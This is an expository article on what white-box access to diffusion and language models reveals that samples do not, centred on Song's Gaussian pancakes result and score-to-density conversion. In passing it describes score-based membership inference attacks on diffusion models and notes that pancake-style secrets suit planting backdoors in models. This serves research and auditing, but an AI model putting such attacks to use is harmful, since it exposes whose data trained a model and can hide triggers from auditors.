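# What White-Box Access to a Generative Model Reveals That Its Samples Do Not

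## Samples, queries, probabilities and weights: four kinds of access

A generative model is a program that produces new data, such as images, text or protein structures, resembling its training data. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, Dobriban (2025) describes it as a learned probability distribution that one can sample from, usually after supplying an input such as a prompt. The model contains a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Large language models have up to hundreds of billions of weights.

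Someone who wants to know what a generative model contains can collect its outputs or read its weights and intermediate results. The second method certainly provides more data. It is harder to say whether it also provides information that no number of outputs could reveal. The answer depends a good deal on what queries someone without access to the weights can make, and on how much computation is available to each investigator.

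### Diffusion models and language models

The image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. Training begins with a forward process, which ruins the data with noise. In the version that Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning*, analyse, a data point x₀ turns after time t into

xₜ = e⁻ᵗ x₀ + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) z,

where z is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve in as many dimensions as the data has. The share of the original shrinks and the share of noise grows, until practically nothing of the picture remains.

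The model generates a sample by running a reverse process, which starts from pure noise and takes many small steps. Each step stretches the current point slightly, moves it along the estimated score function and adds a little new noise. The score function is ∇ log pₜ(x), the gradient of the log-density of the data after noising for time t. At every point x, it points towards where noised data become more common. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) notes that the reverse process depends on the data only through the score estimates.

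Nobody can write down the density of photographs, so a network has to learn the score from examples. This is feasible because the same arrow has another expression, which Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, derive. In the notation above it reads

∇ log pₜ(x) = (e⁻ᵗ m(x) − x) / (1 − e⁻²ᵗ),

where m(x) is the average of all the clean data points that could have led to the noisy point x, with the likelier ones counting for more. Knowing the score therefore amounts to knowing the best guess at the clean picture behind a noisy one. Developers add known noise to a training image, let the network predict that noise, and penalise the squared error. The predicted noise is the score times a known factor. People call the network a denoiser for this reason.

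A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("encoded" might split into "en", "code" and "d"). Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To generate text, it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model computes the probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Training raises the probability that the model gives to real text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the same model can generate a new passage or compute the probability of an existing one.

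### What the investigator holds

Suppose a company runs a language model that answers letters from customers, and an investigator wants to find out what is in it.

With sample access, the investigator can get any number of the model's answers but cannot choose the prompts. Query access lets the investigator write the prompts, and also write the first words of an answer for the model to continue. Probability access also returns the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens. After "Dear", for example, these might be 0.62 for "customer" and 0.0003 for "idiot". Some commercial providers offer this in part. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for working out what a model's later training aimed at, reports that certain interfaces return the top-ranked tokens with their log-probabilities, though the list may include only a handful. White-box access means having the weights,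 as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. The investigator can then run the model on a private machine, read any activation, compute gradients, or change a weight and see what happens.

Some of these kinds of access add much more than others. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each of which had probability one half. The probability of the whole answer is about 1 in 10³⁰, so someone who has only samples will almost certainly never see it. Someone with query access can supply the opening of the answer, ask for the next token ten thousand times, count how often the right one appears, and repeat this for each token. About a million short queries estimate the probability of the whole answer to within about ten per cent. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) calculates more generally how many samples can replace direct knowledge of a model's conditional probabilities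 in a statistical test of who wrote a text. Probability access therefore mostly saves money for common tokens, but for a token with a probability of one in a billion it provides a number that would take billions of queries to estimate by counting.

Most of the literature uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access instead, but not consistently. Different papers put token probabilities in each of the three categories. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, classify attacks that use them as black-box, Dobriban classifies them as grey-box, and *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) lists methods based on them as white-box. Two proposals for auditing AI companies, both from January 2026, differ on chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts seeing it as grey-box access, while Charnock,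 Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, let a black-box evaluator see it.

Whether white-box access includes the training data matters more. It does in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), and typically does not in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Wu and Cao include the full training set, and point out that anyone who has it no longer needs membership inference, which means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. Under that definition, white-box access reveals more than any other kind by stipulation, so the comparison teaches us nothing about models. The interesting definition covers the weights and whatever can be computed from them, but not the training data.

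Terminology for diffusion models is also inconsistent. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) studies an attacker who submits a noised image and a noise level and receives the denoiser's predicted noise. It calls this access grey-box because the attacker never sees the weights, while Song calls access to the same numbers, the score estimates, white-box. Both labels are reasonable. An ordinary image service shows its users only finished pictures, so in practice one needs the model to get the scores. But an owner could expose the denoiser alone, and an attack that needs only the scores would then work without the weights. Rao and colleagues, whose attack is of this type, say that it does not apply to services that hide the denoiser.

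### Generators and evaluators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two senses of having learned a distribution D over strings of n bits. The first is having a generator for D, a circuit that takes truly random bits and outputs a string distributed according to D. The second is having an evaluator, which takes a string y and returns D[y], the probability of y under D.

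Chewi and colleagues explain that, if computing time does not matter, a generator can be turned into an evaluator and vice versa. With a generator, we can draw so many strings that the frequency of each one settles at its probability. With an evaluator, we can use rejection sampling, which picks a string y uniformly at random, keeps it with probability D[y], and otherwise tries again. For strings of n bits, this simple method needs 2ⁿ tries on average, or about 10⁹⁰ when n is 300.

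When computing time is limited, a distribution can be easy to sample from even though its probabilities are hard to compute. Kearns and colleagues show this with circuits made only of OR gates. They start from the problem of counting how many ways a set of variables can be assigned 0 or 1 so that every condition in a list holds, where the conditions are of the form "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". This problem is complete for the class #P, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for a vast range of other counting problems. Nobody knows such a method.

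The circuit encodes that count in a probability. For each pair of variables xᵢ and xⱼ, it draws an extra random bit z and outputs two bits, z itself and "z or xᵢ or xⱼ". The count can be read from the probability of the output in which z is 0 for the pairs on the list and 1 for all other pairs, and the second bit of every pair is 1. The second bit is automatically 1 when z is 1, but when z is 0 it is 1 only if the pair's condition holds. With three variables and the two conditions above, the three z bits take the required values with probability 1/8, and five of the eight assignments satisfy both conditions, so the output has probability 5/64. Multiplying that probability by 64 gives the count, five. The circuit is easy to run for any number of variables, but an efficient evaluator would solve the counting problem efficiently, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

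Samples, however, are enough to reconstruct this circuit. A gate that combines k random bits outputs 0 with frequency 2⁻ᵏ, so the share of zeros reveals k. The share of samples in which several outputs are all 0 likewise reveals how many distinct inputs their gates have in total. From these counts, Kearns and colleagues reconstruct the wiring, up to the names of the inputs, in polynomial time if each gate has few inputs. White-box access therefore adds nothing to samples here, and the probabilities remain as hard to compute as before.

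Access to a program does not guarantee the ability to answer questions about it. Complexity theorists study this gap as white-box learning. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) considers a learner that receives the circuit that produces labelled examples and can run it at will. Predicting the label of an input that someone else chose may still be hard, because the circuit produces input and label together and need not contain a quick way to compute the label from the input.

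Evaluating probabilities can be easier than generating samples. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* gives a class of distributions for which one can efficiently learn an evaluator, but finding a generator is infeasible. A language model's next-token probabilities make it both an evaluator and a generator. A diffusion model is a generator by construction, but computing densities from its scores takes further work.

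### Two senses of "privileged"

Some information is privileged in principle, meaning that no number of samples can reveal it. For example, a program that prints fair coin flips might have a password in an unused line of its code. The flips cannot reveal the password because their distribution is the same whatever the password is.

The list of training examples is the case that matters in practice. If training were perfect, two networks trained on different photographs of the same sorts of things could produce exactly the same distribution, and the pictures they generate would not reveal which photographs went into which network. Rao and colleagues observe that real models fall short of this ideal. Because the training set is finite, the best denoiser for it takes the average m(x) over the training images alone, and its scores pull towards those images. The outputs can then carry traces of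 the training set too. Membership is therefore privileged in principle only for an ideal model, and experiments are needed to determine how much more an actual model's weights reveal than its outputs do.

Facts about the distribution itself are never privileged in that sense, because enough samples determine any distribution to any desired accuracy, and unlimited computing can extract whatever follows from it. But the extraction may take impractically long, in which case the information is computationally privileged.

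The exact notion, computational indistinguishability, comes from cryptography. Suppose a test looks at data and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage in telling distribution P from distribution Q is the absolute difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 on data from P and on data from Q. If P and Q vary with the dimension d, they are computationally indistinguishable when no test that runs in time polynomial in d has a noticeable advantage, meaning one that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/d. A test with unlimited time might still separate them almost without error. An efficient test would have no noticeable advantage even with an unlimited supply of samples, because a program that runs for T steps can look at no more than T of them.

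Song's example, Gaussian pancakes, is of this kind. The distribution has a secret direction that its scores reveal. A polynomial number of samples is also enough to approximate the direction by brute-force search over all possible directions, but no efficient way of finding it from samples is known or expected.

The same division applies to the behaviour, over all inputs, of a model that takes prompts. If a model gives an odd reply to one meaningless string of thirty letters, that reply is part of its behaviour and queries would eventually find it, but there are about 10⁴² such strings to try.

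### Song's question

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can tell from samples of the pancake distribution whether a secret direction exists, even if it can call a perfect sampler as often as it likes. Yet the sampler produces points arranged along that direction, so a program that has learned to do this ought to contain some information about it. Song therefore asks what we can learn about the distribution from reading the program that we can't learn from its samples: "How much 'knowledge' can we extract with *white box* access to the sampling algorithm?"

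Read strictly, the question is about computational privilege, because it concerns the model's distribution. It excludes training examples and other facts about the model's history, though people who ask for a model's weights often want those. It also compares white-box access only with sample access, the weakest of the four kinds. The public can usually query a language model, and sometimes sees probabilities as well, so outsiders may already be able to learn some of what white-box access reveals and samples do not.

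Song also requires the sampling algorithm to satisfy reasonable structural assumptions, and some such condition is necessary. A program that prints plain Gaussian noise would pass as a pancake sampler on every efficient test run without the secret direction, yet it contains no information about that direction. The intuition that a sampler must contain this information therefore holds only if its outputs really follow the distribution, and passing efficient tests does not establish that. Even a faithful sampler might contain the information only in a form that is hard to extract, as the product of two large primes contains the primes. A diffusion model is easier to work with because its design fixes where the score estimates come out, so an efficient test can use them directly.

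## Gaussian pancakes: a secret direction that samples hide and scores reveal

To make Gaussian pancakes, we start with a Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions and choose a direction u, a vector of length one. We then shift each point slightly along u until it lies close to one of a stack of thin, parallel, evenly spaced layers. Stripes are visible when the cloud is viewed edge-on, but from almost any other angle the layers overlap and the cloud looks just as it did before.

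Song writes the density at a point x as

P_u(x) = Q(x) · T(x·u).

Q is the Gaussian. Song follows the lattice cryptographers' convention of scaling it to have density e^(−π|x|²), which gives each coordinate a standard deviation of about 0.4 instead of 1. The number x·u is the position of x along u. The function T is a comb, a row of evenly spaced peaks of equal height. The pancakes have more points than the Gaussian where T is above 1 and fewer where it is below 1.

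A spacing parameter γ and a thickness parameter σ determine the comb. Despite its name, γ is roughly the number of layers per unit of length, so a larger γ puts the layers closer together. To draw a point's position along u, one picks a multiple of 1/γ, giving each multiple m a probability proportional to e^(−πm²), then adds σ times a Gaussian draw and divides by √(1 + σ²) to keep the overall spread the same. In the other d − 1 directions the point is plain Gaussian. Song plots a two-dimensional example with γ = 6, where the layers are about 0.17 apart. At σ = 0.01 they are sharp lines. At σ = 0.25 they overlap so much that, by Song's formula for T, the density differs from the Gaussian by only about 0.25%.

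Anyone who knows u can recognise thin pancakes from a few points, because γ(x·u) is almost a whole number for each one. With d = 100, γ = 20 and σ = 0.002, it is typically within 0.02 of a whole number. For plain Gaussian data, the fractional parts of γ(x·u) would be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Without u, one has to look for something odd in the samples, and the usual statistical checks find nothing. Principal component analysis, for instance, searches for directions in which the data vary unusually much or little. But for γ = 20 and very thin layers, Song's formula puts the variance along u only about 10⁻⁵⁴³ below the Gaussian value, a difference that no realistic amount of data would reveal. The difference is so small because summing a smooth bell curve over a fine, even grid gives almost exactly the same result as integrating it.

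### The evidence that no efficient test exists

One method's failure is only weak evidence that the pancakes are hard to detect, and nobody has proved unconditionally that they are. Ideally, computer scientists would show that the problem is NP-hard, which would tie it to thousands of others they believe are intractable. Song notes that no one has done this for any average-case problem in statistics, where the data are random instead of chosen by an adversary. Researchers therefore rely on two other kinds of evidence.

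One kind rules out classes of algorithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues, who introduced the pancakes in 2017, showed that statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, fail on them. This class includes a large share of standard methods, including those based on moments.

The stronger evidence comes from cryptography. A lattice is an infinite set of regularly spaced points, like the corners of the tiles on a floor. A basis for it is a set of vectors whose sums and differences reach every point. In hundreds of dimensions, it is very hard to find the lattice's short vectors given only a basis of long, nearly parallel ones. Song, Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient test for pancakes would yield an efficient algorithm for lattice problems of this type, even on the hardest lattices. Their proof covers γ of at least 2√d and σ no smaller than some fixed power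 of 1/d.

*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte et al., 2022) starts from learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies many encryption schemes. The goal is to find a secret list of whole numbers s. Each clue consists of a random list a and the remainder when a·s plus a small error is divided by a fixed number. Ordinary elimination of unknowns would find s if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with them. The pancakes are a continuous relative of this problem, since from each sample x we learn that γ(x·u) is close to some whole number, but not which one.

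Under the stronger but still standard assumption that LWE resists even sub-exponential-time attacks, the pancakes are already hard for γ above (log d)^(1+ε), for any constant ε > 0. This allows much wider gaps between layers. At d = 1000, 2√d is 63, while log d is about 7.

More data does not help in these regimes, because the reduction by Bruna and colleagues works for any number of samples. In some other statistical problems, such as finding a signal in a noisy three-way table, a larger sample can make an infeasible computation quick.

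The one known exception is when the layers are extremely thin. If σ is exponentially small in d, the samples are clues with practically no error, and lattice basis reduction finds u in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) explains the best-known such method, LLL, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra Jr. and László Lovász published in 1982. LLL turns a bad basis of a lattice into one whose vectors are shorter and closer to perpendicular.

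The attack works roughly like this. Any d + 1 samples in d dimensions satisfy some linear relation with computable coefficients. The whole numbers nearest to γ(x·u) must satisfy the same relation almost exactly, so basis reduction can search for them, and solving ordinary linear equations then gives u. But LLL guarantees only a fairly short vector, and a great many wrong combinations of whole numbers satisfy the relation approximately, so the attack can identify the right one only if the error is exponentially small. It fails when σ is some fixed power of 1/d, as in Song's theorem.

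### Where the lattice assumptions stand in late 2026

In the summer of 2026 Daniel Simon, whose 1994 quantum algorithm led to Shor's method for factoring, posted a draft claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, including plain LWE. The claim threatened the assumptions behind the pancakes. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm discards too much of its data to work. Any algorithm that keeps only that much data has an exponentially small advantage in guessing even one bit of the secret. Simon posted a revision in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

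Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that on 26 October OpenAI published a proof by its AI refuting the exponential time hypothesis, which held that checking whether certain logical formulas can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof led to attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

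Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes encryption faster. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on them, whereas the hardness of pancakes rests on plain LWE and on problems about lattices in general. Even if someone extended the new attacks to plain LWE, they would take slightly less than exponential time, which is still far slower than polynomial, so the hardness argument for γ above 2√d would still hold. The result for smaller γ needs the stronger assumption about LWE, so a smaller improvement in attacks could undermine it.

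Then on 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results found using unreleased Claude models. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, only a little slower than polynomial. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that, according to a group of cryptographers, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking even the smallest versions of the standards, and the attack does not apply to unstructured lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT called it "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Anthropic said that the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

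So after 2026, the hardness of Gaussian pancakes looked somewhat more secure than the encryption standards did. Song describes both as resting on the same assumptions, but a weakness in structured lattices need not carry over to plain LWE.

### How scores expose the pancakes

Song's theorem is that anyone with sufficiently good score estimates can quickly distinguish a Gaussian from Gaussian pancakes, which no efficient test on samples can do. Suppose we want to decide whether an unknown distribution D is the Gaussian Q or a pancake distribution P_u, with u unknown. For each of a series of noise levels t, we receive a function s_t(x) that estimates the score of D after noising for time t.

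If D is the Gaussian, noising changes nothing, because a Gaussian mixed with Gaussian noise in these proportions is the same Gaussian again. Its score is −2πx at every noise level. If D is a set of pancakes, noise makes the layers thicker, and the score differs from −2πx until the layers have melted together. Song therefore measures the largest gap between the estimates and the Gaussian score:

Δ = max over t of the average of |s_t(x) + 2πx|², with x drawn from Q.

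To estimate Δ, one draws ordinary Gaussian points, evaluates the score estimates at them, and averages the squared gaps at each noise level. This requires no samples from D or from the diffusion model.

When D is the Gaussian, Δ is small because the estimates are accurate. The reason Δ must be large for pancakes is harder to see, because the estimates are accurate only on average over points drawn from the noised data, while Δ averages over Gaussian points, many of which fall in the gaps between layers. In those gaps the estimates could take any value, including −2πx.

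Song gets around this with a theorem about diffusion models that Chen and colleagues proved in 2023. The theorem bounds the error of the reverse process in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The bound has three terms. The first comes from starting with pure noise instead of fully noised data, and it shrinks exponentially with the running time T. The second comes from taking finite steps, and the third is the score error times √T.

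Now imagine that Δ is small even though D is a set of pancakes, and consider what the reverse process generates with these estimates. Since they are accurate for D, the theorem puts its output close to D. But a small Δ means that the same estimates are accurate for the Gaussian as well, so the theorem also puts the output close to Q. The process uses nothing about the data except the estimates, so it is one and the same output in both cases. D and Q must then be close to each other. In symbols, up to constant factors,

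TV(D, Q) ≤ ε + √(Δ · log(K/ε)),

where ε is the error of the output relative to D, and K is a bound on how far D is from the Gaussian by another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Song assumes that the total variation distance between the pancakes and the Gaussian exceeds 1/2, which holds whenever γσ is below a certain constant. If ε is small enough, Δ is then at least a constant divided by log K. When σ is at least a fixed power of 1/d, K grows polynomially in d, so Δ is at least τ, where τ is a constant divided by log d. If the mean squared error of the estimates is at most τ/4, then Δ is at most τ/4 for the Gaussian and at least τ for any such pancakes. The test outputs "Gaussian" if its estimate of Δ is at most τ/2, and "pancakes" otherwise.

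The required accuracy is of order 1/√(log d) because the reverse process has to run for a time of about log d, and the score error builds up as the square root of that time. At d = 1000, the allowed error is about 0.38 times an unspecified constant. A typical Gaussian score vector has length √(2πd), or about 79, so if the constant were 1, the score estimates would have to be accurate to about half a per cent.

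Score estimates might be enormous in the gaps between layers, and a few such values could ruin the average. Song therefore replaces any estimate longer than about √d + 1/σ² with zero. True scores exceed that length so rarely that the replacement barely reduces accuracy, and a polynomial number of Gaussian points is then enough to estimate Δ reliably.

### Reading the direction from the score

The theorem concerns detection, so its conclusion is only that a secret direction exists. An exact score gives away the direction itself, by a short derivation from a formula in Song's paper. The logarithm of the density is log Q(x) + log T(x·u). Taking the gradient gives

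∇ log P_u(x) = −2πx + f(x·u) · u, with f = T′/T.

Adding 2πx to the score leaves a multiple of u at every x, because the position x·u affects only the number f. Dividing that vector by its length gives u or −u, which describe the same pancakes, so one evaluation of the score at almost any point is enough. The method fails only where f is exactly zero, at the peaks of the comb and halfway between them, and a random point has probability zero of lying there.

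For example, in three dimensions, let u = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), γ = 2 and σ = 0.1, so the layers are about half a unit apart. An investigator who does not know u evaluates the score at x = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

The position along u is 0.467. The nearest peak of the comb is at √(1 + σ²)/γ = 0.502, and the others are too far away to matter. With one relevant peak, f is 2π/σ² times the distance to it, which is 628 × 0.0358 = 22.5. The Gaussian part of the score, −2πx, is (−1.88, −3.77, −0.63), and adding 22.5 times u gives

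∇ log P_u(x) = (13.12, 3.73, 14.38).

The investigator sees only these three numbers. Adding 2πx to them gives (15.01, 7.50, 15.01), a vector of length 22.5 with entries in the proportion 2 : 1 : 2. Dividing this vector by its length gives u. The same calculation works in a thousand dimensions, where it takes one evaluation and about a thousand additions and divisions.

With approximate scores, the remainder is f·u plus an error vector. If the error at our point had length 1, the direction would be off by at most about two and a half degrees. But Song's accuracy condition only requires the error to be small on average over the noised data, so the direction could be meaningless at a point in a gap between layers.

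The remedy is to generate many points with the model, add noise up to the level in question, evaluate the score at each point, and find the direction along which the remainders are largest on average. This is principal component analysis again, applied to the scores instead of the samples. For thin layers, f has a root-mean-square size of about 2.5/σ, or 25 in the example. If the root-mean-square error of the scores is 0.5, the estimated direction is off by about 0.5/25 radians, just over one degree. At high noise levels f becomes much smaller than the error, so the noise level should be low enough that the layers are still distinct.

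The investigator can then check the recovered direction on fresh samples by computing γ(x·u) with that direction in place of u. The results cluster around whole numbers only if the direction is close enough to u. Song's detection test has no such check. A large Δ might come from a badly trained model of Gaussian data, and a small one from a model that failed to learn the pancakes.

All of this needs only the denoiser's outputs, not the weights.

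### Enough data, too many directions

Song's brute-force search for u works when γσ stays below a constant, and the number of samples it needs to get within an error η is polynomial in d, γ and 1/η. It uses projection pursuit, an old statistical method that projects the data onto every possible direction and keeps the one along which they look least Gaussian. Once the search finds u, the formula gives good scores, but there are too many directions to try for the search to be practical.

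With d = 100, γ = 20 and very thin layers, we can test a candidate direction v by averaging cos(2πγ(x·v)) over the samples. If v is u, the average is close to 1, because γ(x·v) is nearly a whole number. If v is off by an angle θ, the ordinary Gaussian spread in the other directions blurs the layers, and the average drops to about e^(−πγ² sin²θ), which is 0.22 at two degrees, 0.00007 at five degrees and about 10⁻¹⁷ at ten degrees.

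A search therefore gets no detectable signal until it tries a direction within about two degrees of u. Covering the sphere in 100 dimensions takes more than 10¹⁴⁴ cones of two degrees. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability of chance deviations, implies that a hundred thousand samples are enough to keep any direction far from u from passing by chance, even with that many candidates. Those samples therefore almost certainly determine u, but the known way of extracting it from them takes more steps than any computer could ever perform.

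A score evaluation avoids the search because it returns a vector. A sample x constrains u only by requiring γ(x·u) to be near a whole number, and a vast number of directions satisfy that.

### Who could have trained such a model?

Song calls the score estimates "privileged knowledge", which is right if the model has accurate scores for the pancakes. But the theorem also limits how such a model could be obtained.

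If a developer could efficiently train an accurate score model of the pancakes on samples alone, anyone could use the same method to test samples of unknown origin. Training a model on those samples and computing Δ would show whether the samples came from pancakes or a Gaussian. The lattice assumptions rule out any such efficient test, so no efficient training method can produce accurate scores for the pancakes from samples alone. Song's result even excludes methods whose running time grows like 2^(1/ε²) as the permitted error ε shrinks, because that is still polynomial in d when ε is of order 1/√(log d).

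The size of the network is not the obstacle. Song points out that residual networks, a common architecture, can approximate these scores efficiently, so a suitable set of weights exists and is not even especially large. A developer who knows u can simply build it from the formula. One who does not would have to find u first, at a cost like that of the search above. The secret is in the model only because its maker already had it or did an infeasible amount of work. (The first possibility is what makes pancakes attractive for planting backdoors, which a later section takes up.)

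An honest developer who trained a diffusion model on pancake samples would see exactly the loss expected from Gaussian data. This again follows by derivation from the loss. The average training loss of a network that outputs the plain Gaussian score −2πx depends on the data only through their average squared length, and for pancakes this average matches the Gaussian value to hundreds of decimal places. Better weights exist, but no efficient training can find them. No network beats −2πx on truly Gaussian data, so a noticeably lower loss on held-out samples would show that the data were not Gaussian and give the developer an efficient test for pancakes.

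So honest training would probably produce the generator of plain Gaussian noise from the previous section, which has no secret direction to find. Song observes that generating samples is strictly easier than estimating scores if the samples only have to pass efficient tests run without u. Someone who knew u would detect the failure within a few samples.

The same reasoning applies to any generative model that a developer can train from samples of D with a feasible amount of computation. If a feasible procedure can extract a fact about D from the model's weights, anyone else with samples of D can train a model the same way and apply the same procedure. The fact was therefore already obtainable from samples, even if nobody had thought of this method. Song suggests looking for assumptions about data that would exclude pancakes and make score estimation efficient. If the data satisfied those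 assumptions, the scores would no longer be privileged in the computational sense, since anyone with samples could learn them.

Despite this argument, access to the weights can still be useful for several reasons. What is feasible depends on the budget, and a developer may have spent thousands of times as much on training as an auditor can afford. The developer may also have had information beyond samples, such as labels or knowledge of how the data was produced. If the model's outputs follow D imperfectly, an investigator who sees only those outputs may lack good samples of D. The argument also covers only facts about D, not which examples the developer trained on.

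## Turning scores into probabilities and parameters

Song's test uses score estimates to answer one yes-or-no question about a distribution. Chewi and colleagues prove that accurate scores can also be used to compute, in polynomial time, the probability density of most samples from the distribution, so a diffusion model with accurate scores is close to being an evaluator as well as a generator.

### The likelihood identity

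The conversion rests on an exact formula. Take a clean data point x₀ with d coordinates and noise it as in the first section, xₜ = e⁻ᵗ x₀ + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) z. The noise z is again an ordinary standard Gaussian, so the Gaussian score is −x here and not −2πx. Let sₜ be the true score ∇ log pₜ at noise level t. Then for any final time T,

−log p₀(x₀) = ∫₀ᵀ E[ |sₜ(xₜ)|² + 2 z·sₜ(xₜ)/√(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) ] dt + dT − E[log p_T(x_T)],

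where E averages over the noise while x₀ stays fixed.

The expression in square brackets is the training loss at x₀ minus a term that does not depend on the network. Training penalises the squared distance between the network's output and −z/√(1 − e⁻²ᵗ), which is the added noise converted into a score. Expanding the square gives the bracketed expression plus that term, |z|²/(1 − e⁻²ᵗ). The integral therefore adds up an ideal denoiser's errors on noised copies of x₀, and larger errors mean a lower density at x₀. The last term approaches the constant (d/2) log(2πe) as T grows, because x_T becomes almost pure noise whatever the value of x₀.

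We can check this by hand for a one-dimensional standard normal. Noising leaves the distribution unchanged, so sₜ(x) = −x at every level. The average of xₜ² is e⁻²ᵗx₀² + 1 − e⁻²ᵗ, and the average of z·xₜ is √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ). The bracket therefore averages e⁻²ᵗ(x₀² − 1) − 1, and its integral is

(x₀² − 1)(1 − e⁻²ᵀ)/2 − T.

With d = 1, the term dT cancels the −T. The last term contributes ½ log(2π) + ½ + e⁻²ᵀ(x₀² − 1)/2. All terms in T cancel in the sum, leaving x₀²/2 + ½ log(2π), which is the negative log of the standard normal density. At x₀ = 2 this is 2.919, so the density is 0.054.

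The general proof tracks log pₜ(xₜ) as noise moves the point away from x₀. Its average rate of change is |∇ log pₜ|² + 2Δ log pₜ + d, where Δ adds up the second derivatives. A model does not supply second derivatives directly, but integration by parts replaces their average with an average of z·sₜ, which you can compute by adding noise and calling the denoiser. Chewi and colleagues list several earlier variants of the identity and suspect that it goes back to Jarzynski's work in statistical physics in the 1990s.

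The identity needs scores only at noised copies of x₀. If x₀ is a typical data point, these copies are typical noised data, where training makes the estimates accurate. Integrating the un-noised score along a path between two points would also give the difference in their log-densities, but the path would usually cross regions with hardly any data, where the estimates can be meaningless, as they can in the gaps between pancakes.

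### From scores to an evaluator

To estimate the density at x₀, one adds noise to x₀ at many random levels, evaluates the score estimate at each noisy point, and averages the bracketed term. Adding the known constants gives an estimate of −log p₀(x₀).

Chewi and colleagues bound the error in terms of a number L such that the score changes between any two points by at most L times their distance. For pancakes L is about 1/σ², so thin layers require many score evaluations. To get the log-density right to within ε on average, the method needs about L·d²/ε² score evaluations per point. The root-mean-square error of the scores, with the squared errors added up over all noise levels, must be at most about ε/√(d log L). Both figures leave out constants and some logarithms. The result also requires that the second moment of the data grow no faster than a power of d.

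A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. For ε = 0.1, the guarantee then takes about a billion times L evaluations and requires a score error of at most 0.0018/√(log L). Generating samples is less demanding, because a score error of a given size leads to a total variation error of about the same size, without the extra factor of √d, which is about 55 here. A model can therefore be provably good at generating samples and still have scores too inaccurate for this guarantee on its densities.

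The guarantee bounds the average error over points drawn from the distribution itself. If the average error in the log-density is 0.01, Markov's inequality implies that the density is right to within about 10% for at least 90% of such points, and to within a factor of e, or about 2.7, for at least 99%. Covering more points at the same precision requires more accurate scores, and whether some generic procedure could avoid this requirement is an open problem. The estimate could be anything at points that the distribution almost never produces, so an investigator who wants the density of a very strange image may get a useless number.

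For the same reason, the estimated densities need not integrate to one. The method treats each point separately, and nothing limits its output over the huge volume where the true density is close to zero. Suppose the estimates were perfect on 99% of the probability mass but integrated to 50 because of that volume. Dividing by 50 would produce a proper density but make every good estimate 50 times too small. In high dimensions, computing the integral is usually infeasible. For many purposes this does not matter. Ratios between the densities of two typical points remain meaningful, and averaging −log of the estimates over samples gives the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is.

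Some data have no density, for example if they take only discrete values. The method then gives the density of the data after noising for a short time τ, using about d²/(τε²) evaluations.

Samples alone can also provide a density estimate, but the number needed grows rapidly with dimension. For densities on an interval that have two well-behaved derivatives, the best worst-case error with n samples shrinks like n^(−2/5). Chewi and colleagues show that learning the scores and converting them to a density matches this rate up to a factor of √(log n). In d dimensions the exponent is −2/(4 + d). Ignoring constants, a hundred thousand samples give an error of about 0.01 in one dimension, while an error of 0.1 in 100 dimensions would take about 10⁵² samples.

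Someone who already has accurate scores avoids that requirement, but whoever trained the model had to meet it, unless they could correctly assume more about the structure of the data.

### Estimating parameters

Sometimes we know the form of a distribution, but a few of its parameters are unknown. Suppose one-dimensional data come from two Gaussians of width 1, centred at −10 and +10, and an unknown share w of the data comes from the one at +10.

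The un-noised score is almost useless for finding w, the weight of the hump at +10. Near +10 the score is about −(x − 10) whatever w is, because the hump at −10 contributes practically nothing there. The score depends much on w only midway between the humps, where there are practically no data. After noising for t = log 10, or about 2.3, the humps still have width 1 but their centres are at −1 and +1, so they overlap. The score at zero is then 2w − 1, so if the model returns 0.4 there, w is 0.7.

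This is roughly why implicit score matching, an older training method that uses only the un-noised score, can waste data. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski showed in 2023 that when a distribution has several peaks, implicit score matching can be much less accurate than maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that give the observed data the highest density.

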